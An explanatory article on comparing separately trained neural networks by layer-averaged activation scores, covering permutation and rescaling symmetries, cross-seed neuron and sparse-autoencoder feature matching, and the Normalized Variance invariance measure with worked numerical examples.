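# Comparing Separately Trained Neural Networks by Layer Averages

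## What is compared when two trained networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which are set during training. The program starts with random weights, works through many examples in batches, and after each batch changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces its errors. Training the same design twice on the same examples, from different random weights, usually produces two networks that perform about equally well but have very different weights.

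Researchers often want to know whether two separately trained networks work alike internally. This is hard to test because even a modest network computes tens of thousands of internal numbers for each image, and a number in one network may not have the same role as the number in the same place in the other. One approach is to score every internal number for some property, average the scores over each layer, and compare the averages between the networks.

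### The parts of a small image classifier

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, uses a network small enough to describe completely. The network sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The images are greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, and come from MNIST, a standard dataset for such experiments.

The network's first layer is convolutional and contains 32 filters, each a 3 × 3 grid of weights. The program slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the nine weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Each filter yields a 28 × 28 grid of numbers. Each number is an *activation*, a value the network computes internally for a given input. The grid is a *feature map*, and the component that produces it, here a channel of the layer, is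 a *unit*.

A pooling step then keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks every feature map to 14 × 14. The second convolutional layer has 64 units, each of which takes all 32 shrunken maps as input. Another pooling step follows, then a fully connected layer of 128 units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in every number from the previous step and produces a single activation. The output layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the largest value.

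| Layer | Units | Activations for one image | Weights (without constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 32 channels | 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 | 288 |
| Second convolutional | 64 channels | 64 × 14 × 14 = 12,544 | 18,432 |
| Fully connected | 128 neurons | 128 | 401,408 |
| Output | 10 neurons | 10 | 1,280 |

Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every image. An activation also differs from an *activation function*, the fixed rule that transforms each sum before it moves on. This network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) count the values before and after an activation function as separate activations, which would roughly double the totals for the hidden layers in the table.

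Before training starts, a random number generator supplies more than 420,000 starting weights and the order in which to present the images. The *random seed* is the number that fixes what the generator produces. Mutlu uses the seeds 101, 202, 303 and so on. A *training run* is one complete training from its own starting weights, and the resulting network is a *model instance*. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data.

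A seed can change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds to the existing run at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changes which text is packed together.

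### Scores, and three levels of comparison

To examine a trained network, a researcher feeds it a fixed set of *probe inputs* and records the activations. Mutlu's probe set has 200 test images of each digit, 2,000 in all. The activations of the fully connected layer form a table with one row for each image and one column for each of the 128 neurons. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues call such a table the layer's *representation* in their 2023 survey of the field, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

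A *measure* is a rule that turns one column of this table into one score. If a(x) is the value of activation a on input x, and x₁ to xₙ are the probe inputs, then

score(a) = M(a(x₁), a(x₂), …, a(xₙ)),

where M can be any function that takes n numbers and returns one. A simple choice is the share of probe images on which the activation is above zero, so that a neuron with positive values on 500 of the 2,000 images scores 0.25. The score depends on the images as well as on the network, which is why both networks have to receive the same ones. It also carries much less information than the column it came from. A neuron that is positive only on the 200 images of a three and a neuron that is positive only on the 200 images of a seven both score 0.1.

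Two model instances can then be compared at three levels. The finest level compares individual activations, such as the activation of neuron 17 in one network with that of neuron 17 in the other. This makes sense only if the two neurons have the same role. There is no general reason to expect that, because the units of a hidden layer can be swapped, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" as an example of a claim at the wrong level. They cite work on language models in which the broad mechanism stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training while the neurons involved kept changing.

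A layer-by-layer comparison averages the 128 scores in each network and compares the two means, without pairing units. Repeating this for every layer gives each network a *layer profile*, the sequence of its layer averages from first to last. Other layer-level methods work on the two tables directly. A widely used one is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA has to be calculated again for every new pair of networks, whereas a network's layer averages can be calculated once and compared with those of any network trained later, provided the probe inputs are the same.

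At the coarsest level one number stands for the whole model, such as its accuracy on test images.

### Why equal accuracy does not settle the matter

Two trained networks can be compared by their outputs, as when measuring accuracy, or by their internal activations. Klabunde and colleagues call the first kind of comparison functional and the second representational. Outputs are easy to compare because their meaning is fixed in advance. For example, the output neuron for the digit seven stands for seven in every instance of the model, whereas hidden units have no preassigned meaning.

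Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Two networks with the same outputs may still have different activations.

Accuracy only partly describes even a network's outputs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy at each model size was mostly consistent across seeds, apart from two outlying runs, but that answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, settled at about 0.5.

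Mutlu compared the internal layers of networks that had already reached the same accuracy. Each of 20 pairs began from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, its partner learned them in the reverse order, and then both trained on the same stream of all ten digits. In 16 pairs, the two accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both were at least 97%. At that point, CKA averaged over the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer was about 0.86, and the partners disagreed on about 3% of the test images. Mutlu continued the shared training to 50,000 updates with five further pairs, and the internal differences remained.

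A CKA of 0.86 still means that the networks' activations are much alike. Mutlu trained simple classifiers on each network's fully connected activations, and with 500 labelled examples per digit the classifiers did almost equally well. The networks seem to have held much the same information about the digits, arranged somewhat differently.

Differences of this sort can affect how well a network generalizes after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks, identical except for the seed, on statements about geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The final errors of all 278 fell within a 5% band. They then trained each network on a new task, working out the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest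 of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, depending on the seed.

To test whether the internal arrangement was responsible, they pushed the activations of two weak networks toward those of a strong one. Accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the weak networks to imitate the strong one's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. These results come from a small synthetic world, but Yang and Park also improved weak instances of two Pythia language models by copying activations from stronger ones, provided that the activations came from deep layers.

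### Why researchers compare separate training runs

One reason to compare trained networks is to learn whether a finding about one model holds for others. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a particular set of trained weights from the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had discussed BERT, a Google language model, mostly on the evidence of a few released sets of weights. A result about those weights might reflect BERT's design or a quirk of one training run. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new instances with different seeds so that others could check which was true. Trott raises the same problem for claims about internal mechanisms, since a study of one instance is a sample of one from an ill-defined population.

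Attributing a difference to a change in training also requires separate runs. Suppose a researcher adds rotated images to the training data and finds that some layer now reacts less to rotation. To interpret that result, the researcher needs to know how much the same layer varies between runs without the change. When the changed training can start from an already trained model, Sellam and colleagues pair each altered model with the unaltered one from the same seed to account for the seed's effect. When it cannot, they compare two independent groups of runs and accept a more cautious estimate of the uncertainty. Biderman and colleagues add that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has, in effect, chosen to treat the details of each seed as noise.

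Other researchers study the noise itself, because it bears on how much the outcome of training depends on early accidents. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier, altered one very slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but small changes made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. To find what makes a run good, Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with a different data order, or its data order with different starting weights.

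The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines *path dependence* as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. It lists variation between runs, in behavior and in internal representations, as one component. The essay discusses the implications for AI safety. If path dependence is high, an inspection halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model, but two laboratories with nearly the same recipe may get models that behave differently. Path dependence may differ from one property of a network to another, so a layer profile could be similar across seeds even though the weights differ.

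### The practice and its premises

To compare two separately trained networks, researchers score every activation on the same probe inputs, average the scores over each layer, and compare the averages of corresponding layers. Quiroga and colleagues use this method in their study of invariance because individual activations change function from one set of trained weights to another, while layers, in their view, are more stable. The method requires four premises. The first follows largely from how networks are built. The other three need to be tested by experiment, and may hold for one measure but fail for another.

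1. *Activations do not correspond across training runs.* If neuron 17 had the same role in every instance, averaging would throw away detail for no gain.
2. *Layers do correspond.* A shared architecture guarantees that both networks have a second convolutional layer. It does not guarantee that this layer does the same part of the work in each.
3. *The average repeats across runs.* If a layer's average varies as much between seeds as it does between training methods, a gap between two networks is no evidence about the methods.
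4. *The average is still informative about the model.* An average could repeat perfectly because the architecture alone fixes it, in which case it would reveal nothing about what the network learned.

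## Why an activation has no fixed counterpart in another trained model

Activation 17 in one trained network may fail to match activation 17 in another for three reasons. The other network may have the same unit in a different position. It may hold the same information but spread it differently over several units. Or it may never have learned the feature that the unit detects.

Correctly pairing up the units can undo a reordering completely. Pairing cannot undo a remix, although comparing whole groups of units may. No method can supply a counterpart for a feature that only one network learned.

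### The same units in another order

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the effect of reordering. Network A computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂)

y = 3h₁ + 5h₂.

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Its first unit has incoming weights −1 and 3 and outgoing weight 5, and its second has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3.

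| Input (x₁, x₂) | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The outputs agree for every input because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The outgoing weights have to move with the units. If only the incoming weights changed places, the output for (1, 0) would be 10 instead of 6.

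Comparing units by index gives the wrong result here, even though the two networks are functionally identical. The correlation between unit 1 in A and unit 1 in B is −0.88, on a scale from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for patterns that match up to scale and offset. Comparing the scores of individual units by index also fails. If a unit's score is the share of inputs on which it is above zero, unit 1 scores 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B, and unit 2 scores 0.5 in A and 0.75 in B. The mean score over the layer is 0.625 in both networks.

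This freedom to reorder is called *permutation symmetry*. A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, which is about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ for the 128 neurons in the fully connected layer of Mutlu's digit classifier. Each hidden layer of that classifier can be reordered independently, so the network has 32! × 64! × 128!, or about 10³⁴⁰, versions with the same outputs. The ten output neurons can't be reordered, because the labels fix their order. In a convolutional layer, whole channels can be reordered, but the positions within a feature map can't, because they correspond to positions in the image. The attention heads within a layer of a language model can also be reordered.

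Random initialization does not distinguish between the units of a layer, so training is equally likely to produce them in any order. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early study of the question, starts from this observation. If two runs learned exactly the same 128 neurons, each in its own random order, on average just one neuron would have the same index in both.

### Rescaling and rotation

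ReLU units can also be rescaled, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe in a footnote to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For any positive number s, ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the network's output unchanged. In network A, giving unit 1 incoming weights of 20 and −10 would change its activations on the four inputs to 20, 0, 10 and 40, and an outgoing weight of 0.3 would keep the output the same. Since s can be any positive number, a network has infinitely many rescaled versions, compared with a finite number of permuted ones.

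Rescaling affects only some measures. In this example, a unit's mean activation grows tenfold, but the share of inputs on which it is above zero and its correlation with any other unit stay the same.

Rotations mix units with one another, and they can be applied freely without changing the network's output only where no activation function acts on each unit separately. Suppose network A had no ReLU. Two new units could then replace the old ones with their sum, s = h₁ + h₂, and their difference, d = h₂ − h₁, which is a rotation by 45 degrees apart from a common factor. The next layer could recover the old output exactly as y = 4s + d. With ReLU, this no longer works. For the input (1, 0), the sum before ReLU is 1 and the difference is −3. ReLU sets the difference to zero, so the output is 4 instead of network A's 6.

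In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. This stream can be rotated almost freely without changing the model's output, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. Layers read from and write to the stream through linear steps, so apart from some normalization, nothing singles out individual coordinates. The neurons inside the layers can't be rotated as freely, because an activation function is applied to each one separately.

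Two ReLU networks can still learn different mixes of the same information, even though no symmetry guarantees it. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) explain why the difference may not matter to later layers. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the current layer's activations. If every activation in one group of units is a weighted sum of the activations in another group, and vice versa, the next layer can obtain the same sums from either group. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where one network uses six units to represent human faces and another uses five. One of the six then has no good one-to-one match, although both networks represent the same range of faces.

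### What remains after matching units in image classifiers

Researchers can find out how much of the mismatch comes from reordering alone by searching the other network for each unit's closest match. Li and colleagues did this with four networks modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained the four from different random weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks reached almost the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%.

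Li and colleagues recorded the activations of every unit over the whole validation set, treating a channel as one unit and including every position in its feature map. They then correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another network. They first matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared a partner. In a stricter procedure, they gave every unit a different partner and chose the pairing with the highest total correlation.

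In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Li and colleagues found no match with a correlation above 0.5 for 17% of one network's units in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Matching units by mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, produced much the same pairs. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

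Remixing seems to account for part of what was left over in the early layers. Li and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each unit in one network from the units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a unit fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not say whether those features were unique to one network or whether the fitting had failed. They also found that units within a network differ widely in their average activation, but the distribution of these averages, which does not depend on how units are paired, was almost identical from one network to another.

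Wang and colleagues allowed for remixing from the outset. They write z_x for the list of a unit's activations over all test inputs and ask how closely a weighted sum of units from the other network can reproduce it. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form a match if every unit x in X satisfies

dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε·|z_x|,

and every unit in Y satisfies the same condition with respect to X. The left side is the error that remains after the best possible weighted sum, and |z_x| is the length of the list. The threshold ε is thus the largest relative error that still counts as a match.

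To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and deletes any unit that the remaining units of the other network cannot reproduce within the threshold. It repeats this until there are none left to delete. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet, two families of convolutional image classifiers, using five differently initialized networks in each experiment. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers close to the input had higher scores, which they attribute to the shared images and the small number of weights in early filters. Layers close to the output sometimes had higher scores too, as expected, since accurate networks have to produce the same labels. Even there, almost no single unit had a close counterpart.

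This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found a partner for most units in the first layer. The thresholds explain at least part of the difference. For a single pair of units, a relative error of 0.5 requires a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, while a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a relative error of about 0.87. (Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each unit's mean, so the conversion is approximate.) Many pairs that passed Li and colleagues' test would therefore fail at ε = 0.5. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned different things or their method measures similarity poorly.

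### Matching neurons in language models

More recent counts from language models also show that a minority of neurons have a clear partner. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI design with 36,864 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations on 5 million tokens, or word fragments, of text, and compared the neurons of one reference model with those of each of the other four.

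With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well with almost any pattern. Nandan and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search on a randomly rotated copy of the other model's layer, which contains the same information but has axes with no special meaning. They subtract the best correlation in the rotated copy from the best correlation with a real neuron, and count a neuron as *universal* if the difference exceeds 0.5. For example, a neuron with best correlations of 0.8 in the original layer and 0.25 in the rotated copy is universal, because the difference is 0.55.

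At the last checkpoint examined, three quarters of the way through training, 5.71% of neurons were universal on average. The figure depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 11.33% at 0.4 and falling to 2.41% at 0.6. These percentages are for pairs of models, so fewer neurons would have a counterpart in all five.

After a quarter of training, 4.74% of neurons were already universal, and more than 80% of these were still universal at later checkpoints. Nandan and colleagues found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than doing the same to other neurons. The low percentage therefore understates how much of their computation the models share.

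Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, match neurons from two models without a numerical threshold. Two neurons match if each is the one in its own model most correlated with the other. They call such pairs Rosetta neurons. Most of their comparisons are between different model families, with up to about 30 billion parameters, but one experiment isolates the effect of the seed by comparing two Pythia models of the same size, trained from different seeds on 300 billion tokens.

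| Pythia size (parameters) | Neurons per model | Matched pairs after training | Share of neurons | Matched pairs before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

The last column shows roughly how many pairs the rule finds in networks that have learned nothing. The rule has no minimum correlation, so some pairs in trained models may also be weakly correlated. But a neuron with two near-copies in the other model can match only one of them.

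The number of matched pairs grows roughly as N^0.68, where N is the number of neurons. Doubling the neurons multiplies the matches by only about 1.6, so the share of neurons with a match falls. Dravid and colleagues found exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 between different model families, in both vision and language models.

They explain the decline with a simple model of competition for neurons. Suppose that a network has more features to represent than neurons, and that the feature ranked r in importance has the value w_r, proportional to r^(−β) with β > 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature from all others. The total isolation available is proportional to N, and training is assumed to divide it up so as to maximize

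Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r).

The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since making a blurred feature clearer helps more than perfecting a clear one. At the optimum, a small increase in isolation adds the same benefit for every feature that has any isolation. This gives s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Larger networks therefore have clean neurons for more features, but the number of these features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. An exponent of 0.68 would correspond to a β of about 1.5.

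On this account, most unmatched neurons are mixtures, and each network mixes its less important features differently. The argument is plausible, but the form of the competition is an assumption, and Dravid and colleagues note that nobody has yet derived it from how networks train.

### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

One might try to unmix the activations with a *sparse autoencoder* before comparing them. This additional network learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has one recognizable meaning, which a single neuron may lack.

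Several groups have trained such autoencoders more than once on the same activations. The language model is the same each time, so any mismatch between the autoencoders comes from their own training. Differences between two separately trained language models would add to this mismatch.

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder has an encoder that detects features and a decoder that rebuilds the activations. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. For Meta's larger Llama 3 8B model, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder,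 30% were shared. Training more autoencoders increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

Much smaller dictionaries give far better agreement. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, 93.3% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose had also found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training.

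An experiment by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggests that a good part of the mismatch is remixing. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, comparing only decoder weights. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but many features appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with 30% or 42%, because the models, layers and dictionaries differ and Paulo and Belrose also required agreement in the encoder.

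Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although individual unstable features hardly ever recurred, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. A simple classifier trained to recognize the unstable directions of one autoencoder worked almost equally well on another. The unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the rebuilt activations much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many.

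*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, offers a more optimistic reading of the same pattern. If a model's activations are sums of a fixed set of elementary features, a small dictionary should recover the most common ones and a larger dictionary should add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by varying the dictionary's size and training data. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match, again at a cosine similarity of 0.7, in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched.

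These results fit the idea that common features recur and rare ones depend on the details of training. Many features in a large dictionary are rare, so the results do not show that each feature is reliable.

### Two runs that start from the same weights

Different starting weights put a network's units in a different order from the beginning. Starting two runs from the same weights may not keep their units in the same order either. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, changing a single weight was enough to make two copies of a network diverge.

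They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. To see how far the copies had drifted apart, Kwok and colleagues measured the *loss barrier*. If θ and θ′ are the two final sets of weights and L is the network's error on the training data, the barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. It is the extra error that appears on the straight line between the two networks. A barrier near zero means that their weights can be averaged without harm.

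Reordering units can create a barrier by itself, as it does between networks A and B. Averaging their weights gives two identical units, each with incoming weights of 0.5 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 4. For the input (0, 1), the averaged network outputs 8, while A and B both output 15. Swapping B's units back before averaging removes the barrier. Kwok and colleagues did the same with their diverged copies, using an algorithm that reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's.

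Reordering did not lower the barriers. The timing of the disturbance mattered far more. Halfway through training, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the random starting weights, still left a barrier at the end. Using a wider, shallower network and starting training more gradually made the copies less sensitive to disturbances but did not eliminate the early divergence.

The algorithm does not always find the best order of units, so a better order might have lowered the barriers. Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same kind of algorithm does reduce barriers somewhat between networks with different starting weights. They also used a version of CKA, which ignores the order of units, to compare activations near the end of the two networks, and found larger differences where the barriers were higher. The copies therefore seem to have learned partly different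 things. Comparing activations by index is not safe even when networks share their starting weights, at least if anything differs in the first moments of training.

### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If neurons are this orderly, perhaps researchers could identify each neuron's job and compare neurons with the same job across models, which might seem to weaken the case that an activation has no fixed counterpart.

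A neuron's function does not determine its index, even when that function is clear. Both units in network A have a single, simple function, yet they can swap positions. In an example from Dravid and colleagues, neuron 2626 in layer 0 of a Pythia model matches neuron 888 in layer 0 of Meta's OPT and neuron 649 in layer 9 of GPT-2. These language models come from different families and differ in more than their seeds, so the change of layer may not be typical of repeated runs, but permutation symmetry predicts the change of index.

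An activation with a clear role in one model may still have no counterpart in another. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to describe autoencoder features, then tested how well each description predicted when the feature was active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best available match in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Features that recurred across seeds were easier to describe on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good descriptions. These results show that an easily interpreted feature can be missing from another run, but they apply to neurons only by analogy, because autoencoder features are not neurons.

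A neuron with a clear function is indeed more likely to have a match in another model. Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons were more selective than unmatched ones, and that the gap widened in larger models. One matched neuron in a Pythia model picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, apparently because it responded to web programming more broadly. Short descriptions of these neurons might put them in the same category, even though their activations are very different.

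That difference would affect any measure computed from activations. Matching neurons by job would therefore need a stricter test than a shared label, and according to the counts for GPT-2 and Pythia, such a test leaves most neurons without a match. A comparison restricted to the matched neurons would cover only a minority of each layer, and those neurons are unusually selective.

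## Measuring the invariance of a single activation

Most activations have no reliable counterpart in another training run, so Quiroga and colleagues first score each activation within its own network. Their score, *Normalized Variance* (NV), compares how much the activation varies across rotated, scaled or shifted versions of one image with how much it varies across different images.

### Invariance and equivariance

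A function f is *invariant* to a transformation t, such as a rotation by 90 degrees, if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. For a set of transformations t₁ to tₘ, invariance means that

f(t₁(x)) = f(t₂(x)) = … = f(tₘ(x)).

A function f is *equivariant* to a transformation t if applying t to the input changes the output in a predictable way, meaning that some transformation t′ of the output satisfies f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)). Invariance is the special case in which t′ changes nothing. In another special case, *same-equivariance*, t′ is the same as t, so rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the feature map by 90 degrees. The two transformations can also differ, for example if rotating the image shifts the feature map sideways.

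The output of a digit classifier should be invariant to small shifts, because a seven moved by two pixels is still a seven. Its first convolutional layer is instead equivariant to shifts, so moving the image by two pixels moves every feature map by two pixels, apart from effects at the edges. An activation at a fixed position in the map may then drop from a high value to zero, even though the layer still holds the same information.

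NV counts such a drop as a lack of invariance. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) note that measures scoring one neuron or channel at a time cannot distinguish invariance from equivariance. They also object that averaging these scores treats units as independent, whereas a network may encode an object's position or angle in the joint activity of many units.

Invariance is much easier to measure than equivariance, which is one reason to start with it. To test for equivariance in general, a researcher has to guess the form of t′ and fit its parameters, although for same-equivariance t′ is already known. In a doctoral thesis, *Medidas de Invarianza y Equivarianza a Transformaciones en Redes Neuronales Convolucionales* (2020), Quiroga measures same-equivariance by undoing the transformation before comparing the values, for example by rotating each feature map back. Quiroga later published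 these measures in *Invariance and Same-Equivariance Measures for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) and in an open-source library, tmeasures.

### From a matrix of values to one score

To score an activation a, Quiroga and colleagues take n images and m transformations and apply every transformation to every image. They arrange the resulting values in a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each transformation:

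ST(i, j) = a(tⱼ(xᵢ)).

The transformations apply only to the input of the whole network, never to the input of an intermediate layer, so each pass through the network supplies one entry in every activation's matrix. Even for Mutlu's small digit classifier, which has 37,770 activations, 2,304 images and 2,304 transformations would produce about 200 billion numbers, or 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. To avoid storing them, the program updates running means and variances as the values arrive.

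The variance of a list of r numbers is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by r − 1. Quiroga and colleagues define

TV = the mean of the variances of the n rows,

SV = the mean of the variances of the m columns,

NV = TV / SV.

*Transformation Variance* (TV) captures how much the activation changes when the image stays the same and the transformation varies. *Sample Variance* (SV) captures how much it changes when the transformation stays the same and the image varies. An example with two images and three rotations shows the calculation:

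| | 0° | 120° | 240° | Variance of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Variance of the column | 8 | 8 | 8 | |

TV is 1, SV is 8 and NV is 1/8, or 0.125. The activation depends a little on the angle and much more on which image the network receives.

A simpler measure would be the variance of all six numbers together, which is 5.6. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues introduced NV, under the name V, in *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks* (2019). They rejected the overall variance because it mixes the two sources of variation. Rearranging the six numbers into the rows (1, 3, 6) and (2, 5, 7) leaves the overall variance at 5.6, but TV rises to 6.33 and SV falls to 1, so NV becomes 6.33. The rearranged activation responds mainly to the angle and hardly distinguishes between the images.

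An NV of 0 means that the activation is exactly invariant on the images and transformations tested. If the NV is below 1, switching to a different image affects the activation more than transforming the image does, and Quiroga and colleagues call the activation approximately invariant. Above 1, transforming the image has the larger effect. At 1, the two effects are equal, perhaps because the dataset already contains objects at many angles or sizes, or because of how the network was trained.

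Calling every activation with an NV below 1 approximately invariant is generous. If the entries in the matrix were random noise, unrelated to the image or the transformation, TV and SV would be about equal and NV would be close to 1. An activation with an NV of 0.9 is therefore not much steadier under transformation than noise. Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that no proper theory of approximate invariance exists, so they kept the plain ratio, in which 0.5 means that SV is twice TV, instead of rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

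### Why TV needs a denominator

A TV of zero means an activation is exactly invariant, but any other value is hard to interpret because it depends on the activation's scale. Multiplying all six numbers in the table by ten raises TV from 1 to 100 and SV from 8 to 800, while NV stays at 0.125. A ReLU unit can be rescaled this way without changing the network's output, so comparing TVs could suggest a difference in invariance where there is none.

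Quiroga and colleagues ran most of their experiments on SimpleConv, a plain convolutional network, with MNIST digits and the small photographs of CIFAR10. In the networks they trained, TV and SV had similar magnitudes within a layer, but both were much lower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and much lower on MNIST than on CIFAR10.

They considered other ways of correcting for scale. The difference TV − SV would still depend on scale, and dividing the standard deviation by the mean would cause problems in the many networks designed to keep the mean activation near zero. They allow standard deviations to replace variances in the ratio for numerical stability. This changes the result, from 0.125 to about 0.35 in the example, so the two versions should not be mixed in a comparison.

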